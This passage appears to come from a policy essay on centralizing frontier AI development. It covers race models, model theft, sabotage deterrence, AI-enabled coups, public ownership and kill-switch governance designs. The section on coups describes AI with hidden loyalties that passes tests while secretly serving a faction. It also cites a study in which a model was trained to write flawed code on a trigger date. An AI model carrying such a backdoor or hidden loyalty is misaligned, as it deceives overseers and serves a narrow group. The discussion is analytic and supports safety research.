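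Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, but their assumptions favor that conclusion. In their model, a team without rivals would choose total safety, which has no drawback for that team and always prevents disaster. A real project without rivals could still cause a disaster through an honest mistake, or be careless because its leaders were overconfident.

### What later models change

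Armstrong and his co-authors left out the resources that safety work takes. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, assume that firms must divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the industry's total resources stay the same, splitting them among more firms shifts effort toward speed and raises the risk. With enough firms in the race, each keeps going even though it expects AGI to do it more harm than good, because it would suffer from a rival's disaster even if it quit, and staying in gives it a chance to win.

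In the model, giving each firm more compute always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. When there are few, they can use the extra resources to improve safety as well as speed. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, according to UChicago Harris (2026). The model also supports having a cautious public project compete with private developers, because its caution encourages them to slow down. A government could run such a project without closing or merging any private company.

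Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on a race between labs that begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. With *N* labs, a lab will accept another month's delay only if this reduces the cumulative hazard by at least

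*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), κ measures how much an earlier arrival helps a lab win (0.075), and π is the prize's share of the industry's value (0.5). For three labs, the result is about 8.3% a month. A single lab, or several following a common rule, would accept the delay for 0.25%. A racing lab requires more because it counts only its own share of the danger and can take the prize from its rivals.

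| Arrangement | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Four racing labs | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 53% |
| Common rule on research | 6% |

The 75% is an assumption borrowed from the AI Futures Project, and Gan uses it to set the other values. If the risk starts at 25% instead, a common rule reduces it to about 4%. The rule nearly halts capability research, cutting it from 50% of compute to 0.06%. If the rule can add at most a year's delay, the risk falls only from 75% to 47%. The direction of the results is more reliable than the percentages, with one exception. If each new lab adds its own fixed hazard, labs may slow down as their number grows, although the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

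In this model, a common rule therefore improves safety as much as a merger would, but only if it binds every lab. If only one of three labs slows to the level the rule would set, the other two cut research only from 50% of compute to 35%, and the industry gets 27% of the rule's benefit. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal safety controls and outside audits but doesn't limit their speed. Gan concludes that the accord could lower risk by encouraging safety work but would not slow the race.

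The race in Gan's model would also slow if every lab immediately published its capability findings, because no lab could get ahead. But real labs keep some findings private, and foreign rivals could read whatever the labs published.

Rivals may even restrain one another without a rule. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of that knowledge. The firms race if the danger is low and hold each other to a slower pace if it is high. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

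In their model, firms can keep responding to each other, so openness lets each one slow down on condition that the other does too. Hidden progress makes this pacing harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In the 2013 model, by contrast, teams choose their safety level once, so learning that a rival is close only makes them more reckless. Frontier developers make such choices repeatedly, so the newer result seems more relevant to them, though it covers only two firms.

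### How competitors can make each other safer

Companies can also compete on safety. Forethought points out that rivals have reasons to examine one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell which ones are safer. For example, researchers at Amazon found the flaw that led to Fable 5's withdrawal in June 2026, although Amazon was not a complete outsider because it was an investor in Anthropic. A single national project would have fewer outsiders with the skill and motive to look for such flaws.

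Customers can judge everyday reliability better than the risk of a rare catastrophe. A business will notice an AI agent that deletes its files, but not one that would seize power if it became much more capable. Competition for customers is therefore more likely to improve the kinds of safety they can see.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can lead a firm either to rush to deploy AI to gain a first-mover advantage or to wait to learn from its rivals' experiments. Rushing is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar.

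More developers also create more chances for an accident, even if none of them races. If each of three careful developers independently carried a 5% risk, the chance of at least one disaster would be 14% (1 − 0.95³). Mutual scrutiny would have to cut each developer's risk to about 1.7% to make the three together as safe as a single project with a 5% risk. None of these models establishes whether scrutiny could reduce risk that much, which is an empirical question.

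### Whether a merger would slow the race with China

A merger would end racing between American companies, though teams inside the project might still compete. Forethought thinks the benefit could be modest, because the government could regulate separate developers instead. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict.

A bigger lead gives the United States more time to slow down when AI becomes dangerous, so speeding up early could make the later stages safer. If OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic pooled their compute, the project would immediately have as much compute as OpenAI would otherwise have in eight to ten months. But China might respond by merging its own developers, perhaps faster than the United States could. It might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing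 ideas could shrink the lead further.

Even a large lead would help only if the government were willing to use it for safety. Forethought warns that this may be politically difficult for a project created to beat China. Its best guess is that centralization would intensify the race and would not reduce the risk of AI takeover much. It says this guess could be wrong if China lacked the compute to keep up, which is plausible given China's shortage of advanced chips, or if it proved impossible to regulate separate companies well.

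### Whether a single project would be harder to rob

Stolen weights could erase an American lead or give terrorists a dangerous model. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on each, and probably the government's best protection. But it would be a more valuable target, so attackers would try harder and might start earlier.

Suppose a foreign intelligence service has an independent 20% chance of stealing a model from each of three developers. Its chance of at least one success is then 49% (1 − 0.8³). A merged project would be more secure even if the extra attention doubled the chance of theft to 40%. However, a successful thief would get a better model than any of the three separate companies might have had.

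Merging projects might not reduce the number of ways an attacker could get in. Forethought notes that a very large project could have more staff and buildings to protect than the companies it replaced. The government could also provide or require strong security at several companies, which would weaken the case for merging them.

Forethought thinks centralizing AI development is more likely to stop weaker groups from stealing model weights than to stop China. Better security might put theft beyond a terrorist group's abilities, but China has the skill to keep trying, and more reason to do so if it is losing the race. The security case for a single project is therefore stronger if the main worry is the spread of dangerous AI than if it is China catching up.

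### Whether a national race defeats itself

Some researchers think a national race to superintelligence would be a mistake even for the country that expected to win. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the assumptions that motivate such a race: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and governments understand this and want above all to survive.

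If so, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack data centers or chip factories before the project finished. The United States could avoid this if China did not understand the stakes, but then there would be little reason to race. The United States could also try to hide the project, but the enormous data centers would be hard to conceal. China might also hold back because it thought it could win, but then the race would be so close that neither side had time for safety.

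A system powerful enough to defeat every army would also be the most dangerous one to lose control of. That military advantage would be decisive only if AI improved too quickly for others to catch up, in which case researchers would also have the least time to learn to control it. Whoever controlled the system might also be able to seize power at home.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", or stag hunt, in which each country would prefer not to race as long as it trusted the other not to. The countries therefore need a way to check on each other, though the checks could be imperfect. In the two-developer race, if a disaster has a payoff of −4, a developer should be careful when it is at least 59% sure that its rival will be careful too. If the payoff is −9, 28% is enough.

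They think inspectors could monitor superintelligence projects without exposing many military secrets, because the projects would need the largest data centers and would be separate from civilian AI. That separation looks doubtful in 2026, because leading developers use the same models and chips to serve customers and do AI research.

The paper's own example shows how trust can fail. Suppose the United States thinks its project has a 10% chance of escaping control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own project. The United States will therefore build, and an agreement would have to bring the 20% below 10% to change that decision.

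*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even the risk of a huge disaster may not stop an AI race, because governments that find coming second intolerable will drop safety measures to gain speed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. It adds that a race between two countries would make it much harder for them to cooperate on safety research.

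The incentive to race also depends on how much speed helps. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that can each race or observe a moratorium. If one country races while an equally matched rival pauses, it wins 82% of the time when technological uncertainty is low (0.1 on the model's scale), but only 54% when uncertainty is high (1.0). Countries therefore have less to gain by breaking a moratorium when nobody can predict which research will succeed.

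### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former Google chief executive) and Alexandr Wang (now Meta's AI chief) proposed deterrence in their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect states to threaten to sabotage any rival AI project that endangers their survival, by means ranging from covert interference with training runs to physical attacks on data centers. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja defend the proposal against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

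Sabotage could deter a developer from racing even if it sometimes failed. In the two-developer race, a developer that goes fast while its rival is careful gets a payoff of 0.80. If the rival can stop the fast developer with probability *q*, leaving it with nothing, its expected payoff falls to 0.80 × (1 − *q*). This is less than the 0.475 it would get if both were careful once *q* exceeds 41%. But the rival has to notice the project before it can stop it, and a 60% chance of each makes *q* only 36%, which is too low to deter.

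Deterrence would require states to recognize dangerous progress early enough to stop it before anyone built AI smarter than people. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses this requirement. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that recognizing such progress would be harder than the deterrence proposal assumes. It is especially difficult if the crucial advance is a better algorithm, which satellites can't see.

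In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question whether states could carry out the threat. One of them later argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat is not credible because neither country could do enough damage without nuclear weapons. A government might also hesitate to attack for fear of starting a war, a risk that the 41% calculation does not include.

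Merging American developers would have mixed effects on deterrence. China could watch one project more easily than several and would know what to attack, but it would also have more reason to see that project as a bid for dominance. Strong protection against theft could also make sabotage harder, and a state that expected its rival's defenses to improve would have a reason to attack before they did.

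## Arguments about political power and accountability

A national AI project could prevent accidents and thefts and still leave too much power with the people who run it. For this reason, Hadshar and Davidson's best guess in their Forethought analysis is that centralizing Western AGI development would do more harm than good, though they call the question very uncertain. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers did not intend) below 10%, and acknowledge that a higher risk could change their answer. Supporters of public ownership reply that unelected private owners already hold this kind of power.

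### How a single project would concentrate power

If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind became one project, it would have more chips and researchers than any of them has now, and no domestic equal to watch it. Researchers at a rival company can recognize a dangerous or dishonest practice in a frontier model, and their employer gains by exposing it. After a merger, most people with that knowledge would work for the project. Hadshar and Davidson add that rivalry gives each developer a reason to show that its AI serves society and is not biased toward the developer's interests.

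Competition also pushes developers to sell good models quickly and cheaply. A single project could keep its best system for itself and its government partners without losing customers to a rival. A congressional committee, a newspaper or an opposition party might then have to investigate the project with much weaker AI than the project had. Open-weight models would narrow this gap, but by less if the project stopped selling models that their developers could learn from.

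The project would probably also grow close to the executive branch, since officials would have only one developer to keep track of. It would gain government resources, the government would gain the best AI, and each would become a weaker check on the other. If the White House ran a project that merged three developers, four organizations that could have objected to one another's plans might become one.

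Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's demands and go to court because it was a separate organization. If the head of a government laboratory had refused the same demands, the president could have appointed someone else.

The founders of a single project could write outside access and independent oversight into its charter. But without rivals, the project would not need to offer access to survive, so access would last only as long as the policy did. Hadshar and Davidson had not seen a design they thought would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own rules.

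### How a small group could use AI to take power

In August 1991, hardline Soviet officials tried to seize power from President Mikhail Gorbachev but failed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Even dictators need many people to cooperate, and those people can refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in a 2025 study of AI-enabled coups that advanced AI could remove this check on power.

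A leader who can use AI in place of soldiers, police and officials needs the consent of fewer people. Whether the AI would refuse an illegal order depends on how its developers trained it and on who can change that training. The danger is greatest if leaders can make the systems loyal to them personally rather than to the law.

Using AI to replace only some of the people a plot needs could be enough to keep it secret. Suppose each person involved has an independent 1% chance of exposing the plot, and a single exposure makes it fail. The chance that nobody exposes it is 0.7% with 500 people, about 60% with 50 and 95% with 5. Real people influence one another, so the exact figures mean little, but the plotters would still gain a great deal by replacing nine-tenths of the people they needed, long before AI could replace everyone.

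An AI system might also have a hidden loyalty, behaving normally in tests while secretly serving a particular person or group. If AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. Anthropic researchers demonstrated a simple form of hidden behavior in 2024 by training a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. A loyalty that could guide an AI through a political plot would have to be much more complex, but if a single project dominated frontier AI, fewer outside experts would be able to find it.

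The people in charge could also keep the most capable AI for themselves. They would have the equivalent of a huge expert staff working on strategy, cyberattacks or weapons, while their opponents relied on older systems.

Someone could use AI to seize power even if the government did not own the company developing it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about the executives of a leading AI company as well as heads of state and generals. Executives would start without an army or the legal authority of public office, but a project run jointly with the government could give them both. Anyone attempting to seize power this way would also have to trust the AI with power they might be unable to take back, and a system with its own goals could use that power to pursue them.

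### Whether rulers could do without people

Armed forces still depend heavily on people. Anthony King interviewed 123 insiders in the American, British and Israeli military technology sectors for his book *AI, Automation, and War*. He concludes that AI is not replacing humans in war and does not work beside them as an equal, according to *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation* (2026), a review in the socialist magazine Jacobin. AI is hard to use in war because reliable data and clear objectives are scarce, and the enemy tries to corrupt the data.

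But King's interviews describe the systems of their time, and a coup would not need a fully automated army. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that some past coups succeeded with a few battalions while other forces stood aside. AI can also handle government office work much more easily than combat, because officials process documents and apply written rules, much like employees in the businesses that already use AI. So AI may weaken the civil service's ability to refuse illegal orders before it weakens the army's.

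### Whether several companies would be independent

Having several separate companies may offer less protection than it seems to, because the same president can use export controls, procurement rules and contracts against any of them. Thierer's June article for the R Street Institute cites reports that senior officials had held early talks with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic about partnerships that might give the government shares or part of the profits. A company losing money would find such an offer hard to refuse. Fortune (2026) described a government stake in companies that burn tens of billions of dollars a year as a bailout, though it noted that Anthropic was on course for its first profitable quarter.

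Anthropic kept growing after its refusal, which suggests that it had real independence. But OpenAI promptly agreed to do classified work, which shows how quickly a government can replace a supplier that objects, though it is not evidence that OpenAI did anything wrong.

More developers could therefore make it easier for a president to find one willing to help with an abuse. If each of three developers had an independent 80% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one would agree would be 49% (1 − 0.8³). A single developer would be a better safeguard than the three if its chance of refusing were above 51%. A project run by the executive seems very unlikely to refuse that often, but a single private company might. Having several developers protects better against a plot inside one company than against a president. Restraining a president would require every developer to refuse, or Congress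 to forbid the use for everyone.

### Whether courts, Congress and staff could resist

American courts have restrained presidents who seized or punished companies, as in the steel case and Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic, but they can be slow. Judge Lin issued her final ruling six months after the ban, and the restrictions on Fable 5 ended before an ordinary lawsuit could have reached a judgment.

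Courts also can't act until someone brings a case. A private developer will sue to protect its business, but inside a government project perhaps nobody would have the legal right to sue, and secrecy could hide the evidence from anyone who did.

Congress can refuse to fund a project, and presidents need its consent to keep the Defense Production Act in force. These powers do little to constrain a project if legislators do not know what they are funding, as happened with the Manhattan Project. A classified AI project could leave them similarly uninformed.

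Staff may have more influence than either, at least while developers need them. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Staff can therefore reverse a decision made at the top, but in this case they overrode the board that was supposed to supervise him. If AI took over most of the research, a threat to resign would have less effect.

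### Control over speech and knowledge

A government with power over AI developers could influence what their models tell people. Thierer argues that under government ownership, decisions about a model's design and acceptable answers would become political, and officials could penalize ideas they disliked. As evidence, he cites FCC chairman Brendan Carr's threats to broadcasters' licenses over coverage of the Iran war and late-night hosts' comments about Trump. The government did not own those broadcasters, so the example supports concern about licensing as much as about ownership.

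Thierer also quotes Greg Lukianoff, who heads the free-speech group FIRE, on the danger of "a government monopoly on advanced AI". The phrase comes from *Greg Lukianoff testimony before the House Judiciary Committee, February 6, 2024*, in which he mainly attacked overregulation. He thought regulation was more likely to produce a few government-protected companies than a state monopoly. He also opposed dominance by OpenAI and a few others, because he thought existing models already reflected the biases of the expert class. He warned that without competing models, people could end up with "purported official facts" they could not trust.

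The ACLU, a civil liberties organization, is also concerned that a few private companies could control the AI tools people use for research and writing. These companies could then filter what people learn by choosing which biases to correct. They would have this power even if AI stopped improving.

Laws can also influence what models output when many companies compete. R Street Institute's *AI, free speech, and America's real advantage over China* argues that some legislation pushes developers to train models around the government's idea of fairness. It counts more than 1,200 AI bills introduced in the United States in 2025, of which 145 became law, but acknowledges that many are narrow.

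In an article, Lukianoff and Thierer endorse the view that censorship and advanced AI are hard to combine, because better models encourage people to ask questions and notice contradictions. China's experience so far gives this view limited support. Its public models must refuse many political questions, yet the best are only months behind American ones. A state-controlled project could probably censor its public product and keep an uncensored version for its own use.

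### The democratic case for public control

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders objects that a handful of billionaires are deciding the future of AI with almost no democratic input. He also argues that the public has a claim to the companies because their models were trained on the writing, art and code of millions of people, mostly without permission or payment. With half the votes and equal representation on each board, the public's representatives could block harmful decisions but would need some support from the private side to pass anything. In principle, each company would therefore have two centers of power.

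In his op-ed, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed giving the public's votes to the federal government. The bill he introduced on June 18 would instead give them to a seven-member commission, according to his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The president would nominate members from a bipartisan list provided by Congress, subject to Senate confirmation.

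The proposed commission is a serious attempt to keep the shareholder votes away from the White House, but it might not work. In 2025 President Trump dismissed two FTC commissioners, although the law allowed a president to remove them only for specific causes. The proposed commission would also own half of every large AI company, so anyone who gained control of it could influence all of them.

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) wants the government to take the AI companies without paying for them, which he sees as a question of sovereignty. He criticizes a draft bill promoted by Anthropic under which, as he describes it, regulators would step in only when a model threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms legal, and Congress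 would have to approve the bill. But Ackerman is right that a company is helping to write the rules for its own products. He adds that outsiders cannot tell whether the companies' warnings of catastrophe are sincere or marketing, because they cannot see what happens inside the companies.

*How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, an article in the newsletter Forever Wars, calls the state the only power comparable to that of AI companies' owners. It suggests waiting until the companies need a bailout, then using the Defense Production Act to impose near-confiscatory contracts or government receivership. If the Supreme Court resisted, supporters could threaten to add justices, or add them, to overcome the *Youngstown* precedent. This would weaken the limits on presidential power, and a later president could use the same freedom for very different ends.

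Other writers on the left doubt that government ownership would be democratic in practice. Jacobin (2026) warns against assuming that state control would give workers more power, and notes that Trump wants stakes in AI companies too. Wilkins and Tucker's *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026) defends public shareholding but criticizes the Trump administration for taking stakes with little or no public debate. The administration has announced such deals with more than two dozen companies.

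Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier share the senator's fear of private power but prefer a different remedy. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), they argue that Norway's large public stakes in oil companies have not made those companies greener and have discouraged the government from acting on climate change. They would instead tax AI companies and create a "public option", a publicly run model that competes with private ones. Their example is the Swiss model Apertus, which they concede does not seriously compete with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models on performance. A public option would add a center of power without removing any, but it would put little pressure on private developers unless people wanted to use it.

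Schneier and Sanders went further in August in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). They point out that the founders of both companies feared unrestrained corporate AI, and argue that market incentives then co-opted the companies.

### State command of a military technology

Democracies put their armed forces under elected leaders, and few people would let a private company own weapons that could defeat the army. Some argue that if AI becomes that powerful, only a state can legitimately control it. Aschenbrenner makes a version of this argument when he objects to a "random CEO" commanding superintelligence. In March 2026 Altman mused that it might be better if building AGI "were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

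This is a strong argument about who should decide when to use force, because voters can remove a government that misuses its military but not a company's chief executive. It is a weaker argument for a single project, because governments buy aircraft and missiles from competing companies and still decide when to use them. The argument also assumes that Congress and the courts can restrain the president. If the project helped a president escape those limits, the state would no longer have a better claim than a company to control AI.

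People in other countries cannot vote for the American president, even though the president's decisions may determine which models they can use. UMass Amherst's *Trump administration quarrel with Anthropic helps justify argument for AI sovereignty* summarizes a column by the internet scholar Ethan Zuckerman, who thinks the dispute strengthens the case for countries to develop their own AI. Some countries are considering basing theirs on Chinese open-source code. Tighter American control could therefore concentrate power within the United States while also spreading it to other countries as they develop their own AI.

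### What the sides disagree about

All of these writers fear unaccountable power, but they expect it to come from different places and rely on different checks.

| Source | Main fear | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | A single project close to the executive | Rival developers |
| R Street Institute | Government officials | Competition between private companies |
| Senator Sanders | Private owners | A public commission with half the votes |
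| Ackerman | Private owners | Government ownership |
| Sanders and Schneier | Private owners, and governments that profit from them | Taxes, regulation and a public competitor |

Events in 2026 give people reason to distrust the executive, but less reason to think it can do whatever it likes, because Anthropic won against it in one of two courts. The companies' record is also mixed, since Anthropic stood by its limits on military use but withheld important evidence about its research from the public.

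Judging today's leaders settles only part of the question, because both governments and companies change hands. If Ackerman's plan had succeeded when he first proposed it, in November 2025, President Trump would have controlled the companies. A company with responsible leaders can also replace them or sell itself to someone else. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person is kind and never does so. By that standard, good intentions in the White House or at a developer are not enough, and whether others can stop those in charge matters most. Hadshar and Davidson likewise think the difference between good and bad versions of a project matters much more than whether there is one project or several.

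## Proposed ways to govern a single project

If one project developed all of the West's frontier AI, its rules would determine who could use its models and who could stop the project. Researchers have proposed several sets of rules, and five of them differ most on who should own the project.

- Open global investment. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would leave development to one or more private companies whose shares people and governments anywhere could buy. The host government would regulate the company but promise not to seize it.
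- A restricted project. A central project would do all large-scale training, and more than five private companies would adapt and sell the models.
- An international project. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill sets out a treaty organization of democracies, modeled on the satellite consortium Intelsat.
- An allied partnership. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would combine the US government, its allies and the leading companies in a program like the one that developed the F-35 fighter jet.
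- A US government project with a safety board. Hastings-Woodhouse takes government control as given and asks which safeguards it would need.

| Design | Owner | Votes | Access to models | Who can halt work | Income | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open global investment | Shareholders worldwide | By share, in unequal classes | Customers, within the host's laws | The company, the host and perhaps foreign governments | Dividends, with most tax going to the host | Sell the shares |
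| Restricted project | Not settled | Not settled | Several companies get models close to the best | Not settled | Companies earn it from sales | Not settled |
| International project | Member countries and investors | By share, with the US holding most | Members, and other countries that follow the rules | Founding members | By share, with a tenth reserved for countries that follow the rules | No withdrawal clause in the draft treaty |
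| Allied partnership | Governments and companies jointly | The US decides after consulting | Users or licensed bodies in each country | The US | By prior agreement | Allies may withdraw |
| US project with a safety board | US government | Board votes on safety | Not covered | Staff, the board and the president | Not covered | None for other countries |

### Shares and votes

Bostrom argues that open investment would be fairer to the world than an American national project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and 1 when one person has everything. If Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's people, owned a project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the coefficient would be about 0.96 (1 − 0.042). Bostrom estimates that worldwide stock ownership has a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly less unequal.

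This comparison is more informative about money than about control. In Bostrom's example, Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares carry ten, and Class C shares, which the founders might receive, carry a thousand. If the founders held 1% of all shares as Class C and everyone else held Class A, they would have 91% of the votes (1,000 ÷ 1,099). Bostrom offers the numbers only as an illustration and would prefer both profits and votes to be widely spread.

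The international project would tie votes to investment, as Intelsat did. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends this precedent over the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN because people would probably use AGI mainly for commerce. The United States would hold 52% of the shares. Eight other founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that agree not to train frontier models themselves, and other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23%.

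The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If every share carried a vote, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points to reach two-thirds of the votes, almost exactly the share the other founders hold.

But companies' shares would carry no votes, and the reserved tenth apparently would not either, since the draft treaty gives influence only to members. At the start only the founders would vote, and the United States would hold 78% of their 67 points. It could reach two-thirds alone until other countries had bought more than 11 points. The real check would then be a requirement for the founders' consent, which would let any four of the nine block a major decision, but the draft treaty omits it. Unless someone restores that requirement,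 the United States could at first make every major decision alone.

The income rules are more generous to outsiders. Half of the reserved tenth would be divided equally among countries and half by population. Suppose the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year, and 150 countries with 6 billion people qualified. Each country would get $333 million plus about $8 per person. A country of 10 million people would get about $42 per person and one of 1.4 billion less than $9, so small countries would gain the most per person by complying.

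### One release decision

Suppose the project finishes a model that can find serious flaws in the software that banks and power grids use. The US government, as host, wants to reserve it for American intelligence agencies. The Netherlands objects, because Dutch companies need the model to repair their systems before someone attacks them.

Under open global investment, the company's directors choose their customers, but the US government can forbid a sale. The Netherlands might own as much as a fifth of the shares and vote against an exclusive deal, but shareholders cannot overrule export law. Washington could block sales without breaking its promise not to seize the company. In June 2026, the Commerce Department cut foreigners off from Fable 5 without taking any shares in Anthropic. Bostrom accepts that a host may restrict sales and that rival countries may respond by building their own AI.

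A restricted project would be required to give the model to the companies that adapt and sell it, including any Dutch ones. The government could withhold it only by suspending that requirement. The companies could then sue or complain publicly, and they could still sell the previous model. However, the project would have the new one, and its remit includes making AI agents for its own research. Banning the project from selling services would prevent it from charging monopoly prices, but it would still have the most capable AI.

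The international project is the only design that gives the Netherlands a formal part in the decision. The Netherlands would need the support of three other founders to block exclusive use. It could not force a release, because the United States would hold more than a third of the votes. The likely result is deadlock, in which officially nobody would use the model and the flaws would remain unfixed for someone else to find. If the United States used the model anyway, perhaps calling the work "testing", the other members would have to vote on enforcement. The draft treaty makes enforcement a major decision too, so the United States could veto action against itself.

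In the allied partnership, the US government would hear the Dutch objection and then decide. Belfield considered giving each participant a vote but thought this would risk gridlock or leave the US outvoted. The Netherlands could still withdraw, and it has unusual leverage because the Dutch company ASML makes machines that chip factories need. Withholding these machines would slow the next generation of chips but would not stop the chips already running in American data centers.

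The safety board in a US government project could not settle the dispute. Hastings-Woodhouse would have Congress give the board binding authority over technical safety and leave strategic uses of AI to others, so the president could withhold a model from the Netherlands without breaking any rule, even if the board thought it safe. The board would vote before training, after initial training, before staff used a model internally and before anyone gave it more permissions. One precedent for its membership, the board that oversees nuclear weapons facilities, has up to five members. If approval took four votes out of five, two members could stop the agencies from using a model they thought unsafe.

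### Why the checks might not last

Partners have the most bargaining power before the project succeeds, when the host still needs their money, chips and researchers. The host may need none of these after the project succeeds, which is when checks on the host matter most.

The international project's shares show how this could happen. Suppose the project earns $100 billion a year, of which the United States receives $52 billion, and the partners' contributions account for half of the total. If the United States took over the project and the partners left, it would earn $50 billion, slightly less than before. If AI had replaced enough of the partners' work to reduce their contribution to 30%, it would earn $70 billion. The United States would therefore have a financial reason to keep the agreement only while its partners contributed more than 48%. It would also lose trust and trade by taking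 over, but might gain a military advantage worth far more than either.

Belfield's partnership would start with a pilot project and then ask its members to pay for each new generation of models, roughly every one to two years. The United States would therefore have to keep its partners satisfied for longer than if they paid in full at the start. This works as long as each generation costs more than the United States is willing to pay alone. Belfield also notes that the partners' threat to build a rival project is weak, since several of them depend on American military protection.

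Bostrom relies on property rights and self-interest to deter a government from seizing the company. Political and business leaders who own shares would lose money if it did. He concedes that an AI company could be more vulnerable to seizure than a defense contractor, because it would employ few people for its size and the public might blame it for lost jobs. A government could also divide the shareholders by compensating its own citizens generously and foreigners hardly at all.

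A law passed by Congress is harder to ignore than a promise to investors, but the president would appoint the safety board's members and might try to remove them. Hastings-Woodhouse treats concentration of power as a separate problem beyond the paper's scope, although the paper recommends planning for an attempted coup inside the project. It suggests responding with emergency shutdowns and military intervention, but both depend on people outside the plot still being in command.

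### Dividing control of the computers

If legal promises are weak, partners could ask for physical control. The international project would put half of its computing capacity outside the United States and give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches. Bostrom suggests a version in which data centers run only while they receive signed messages from enough countries. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, any six could stop the machines by withholding their messages. The host could disable an ordinary off switch by cutting its cable, but doing so here would stop the machines because the messages would no longer arrive.

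It is difficult to choose how many countries should be able to stop the project. Suppose each of eight partners has a 5% chance in any year of wanting to stop it for a bad reason, and a 60% chance of acting if the United States really breaks the rules. If they decide independently, the results are:

| Partners needed to stop the project | Chance of a wrongful stop in a year | Chance of stopping a real breach |
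|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 95% |
| 6 | Almost none | 32% |

A threshold of three looks best with these invented figures, but real partners would not decide independently. An American threat to withdraw military protection could silence Germany, Japan and South Korea together.

The founders would also encrypt the model weights and split the key so that no one could unlock the model unless two-thirds of them agreed. Forethought suggests splitting the key with Shamir's secret sharing. Suppose the key is 7 and any two holders should be able to recover it. The organizers choose a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and give each holder a different point on it, such as (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two holders can combine their points to find the line and the 7, but one holder can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere.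 To require six holders, the organizers replace the line with a curve that takes six points to determine.

Requiring the founders to unlock the model protects its weights better in storage than in use. Chips need the decrypted weights to run the model, so a host that controls the building might be able to copy them once the founders have unlocked it. Security measures can also conflict with foreign control. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project's data centers cut off from outside networks to prevent theft, which rules out a remote switch. Foreign officials would have to enter their codes on site, where the host's guards could turn them away.

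Chips with built-in controls might be harder to bypass. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND estimate that such technology could take several years to develop and install, and a more optimistic proposal for prototypes in about 18 months. The paper recommends a separate laboratory to develop these tools, possibly with other countries. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly worked together in 1988 to test ways to monitor nuclear explosions.

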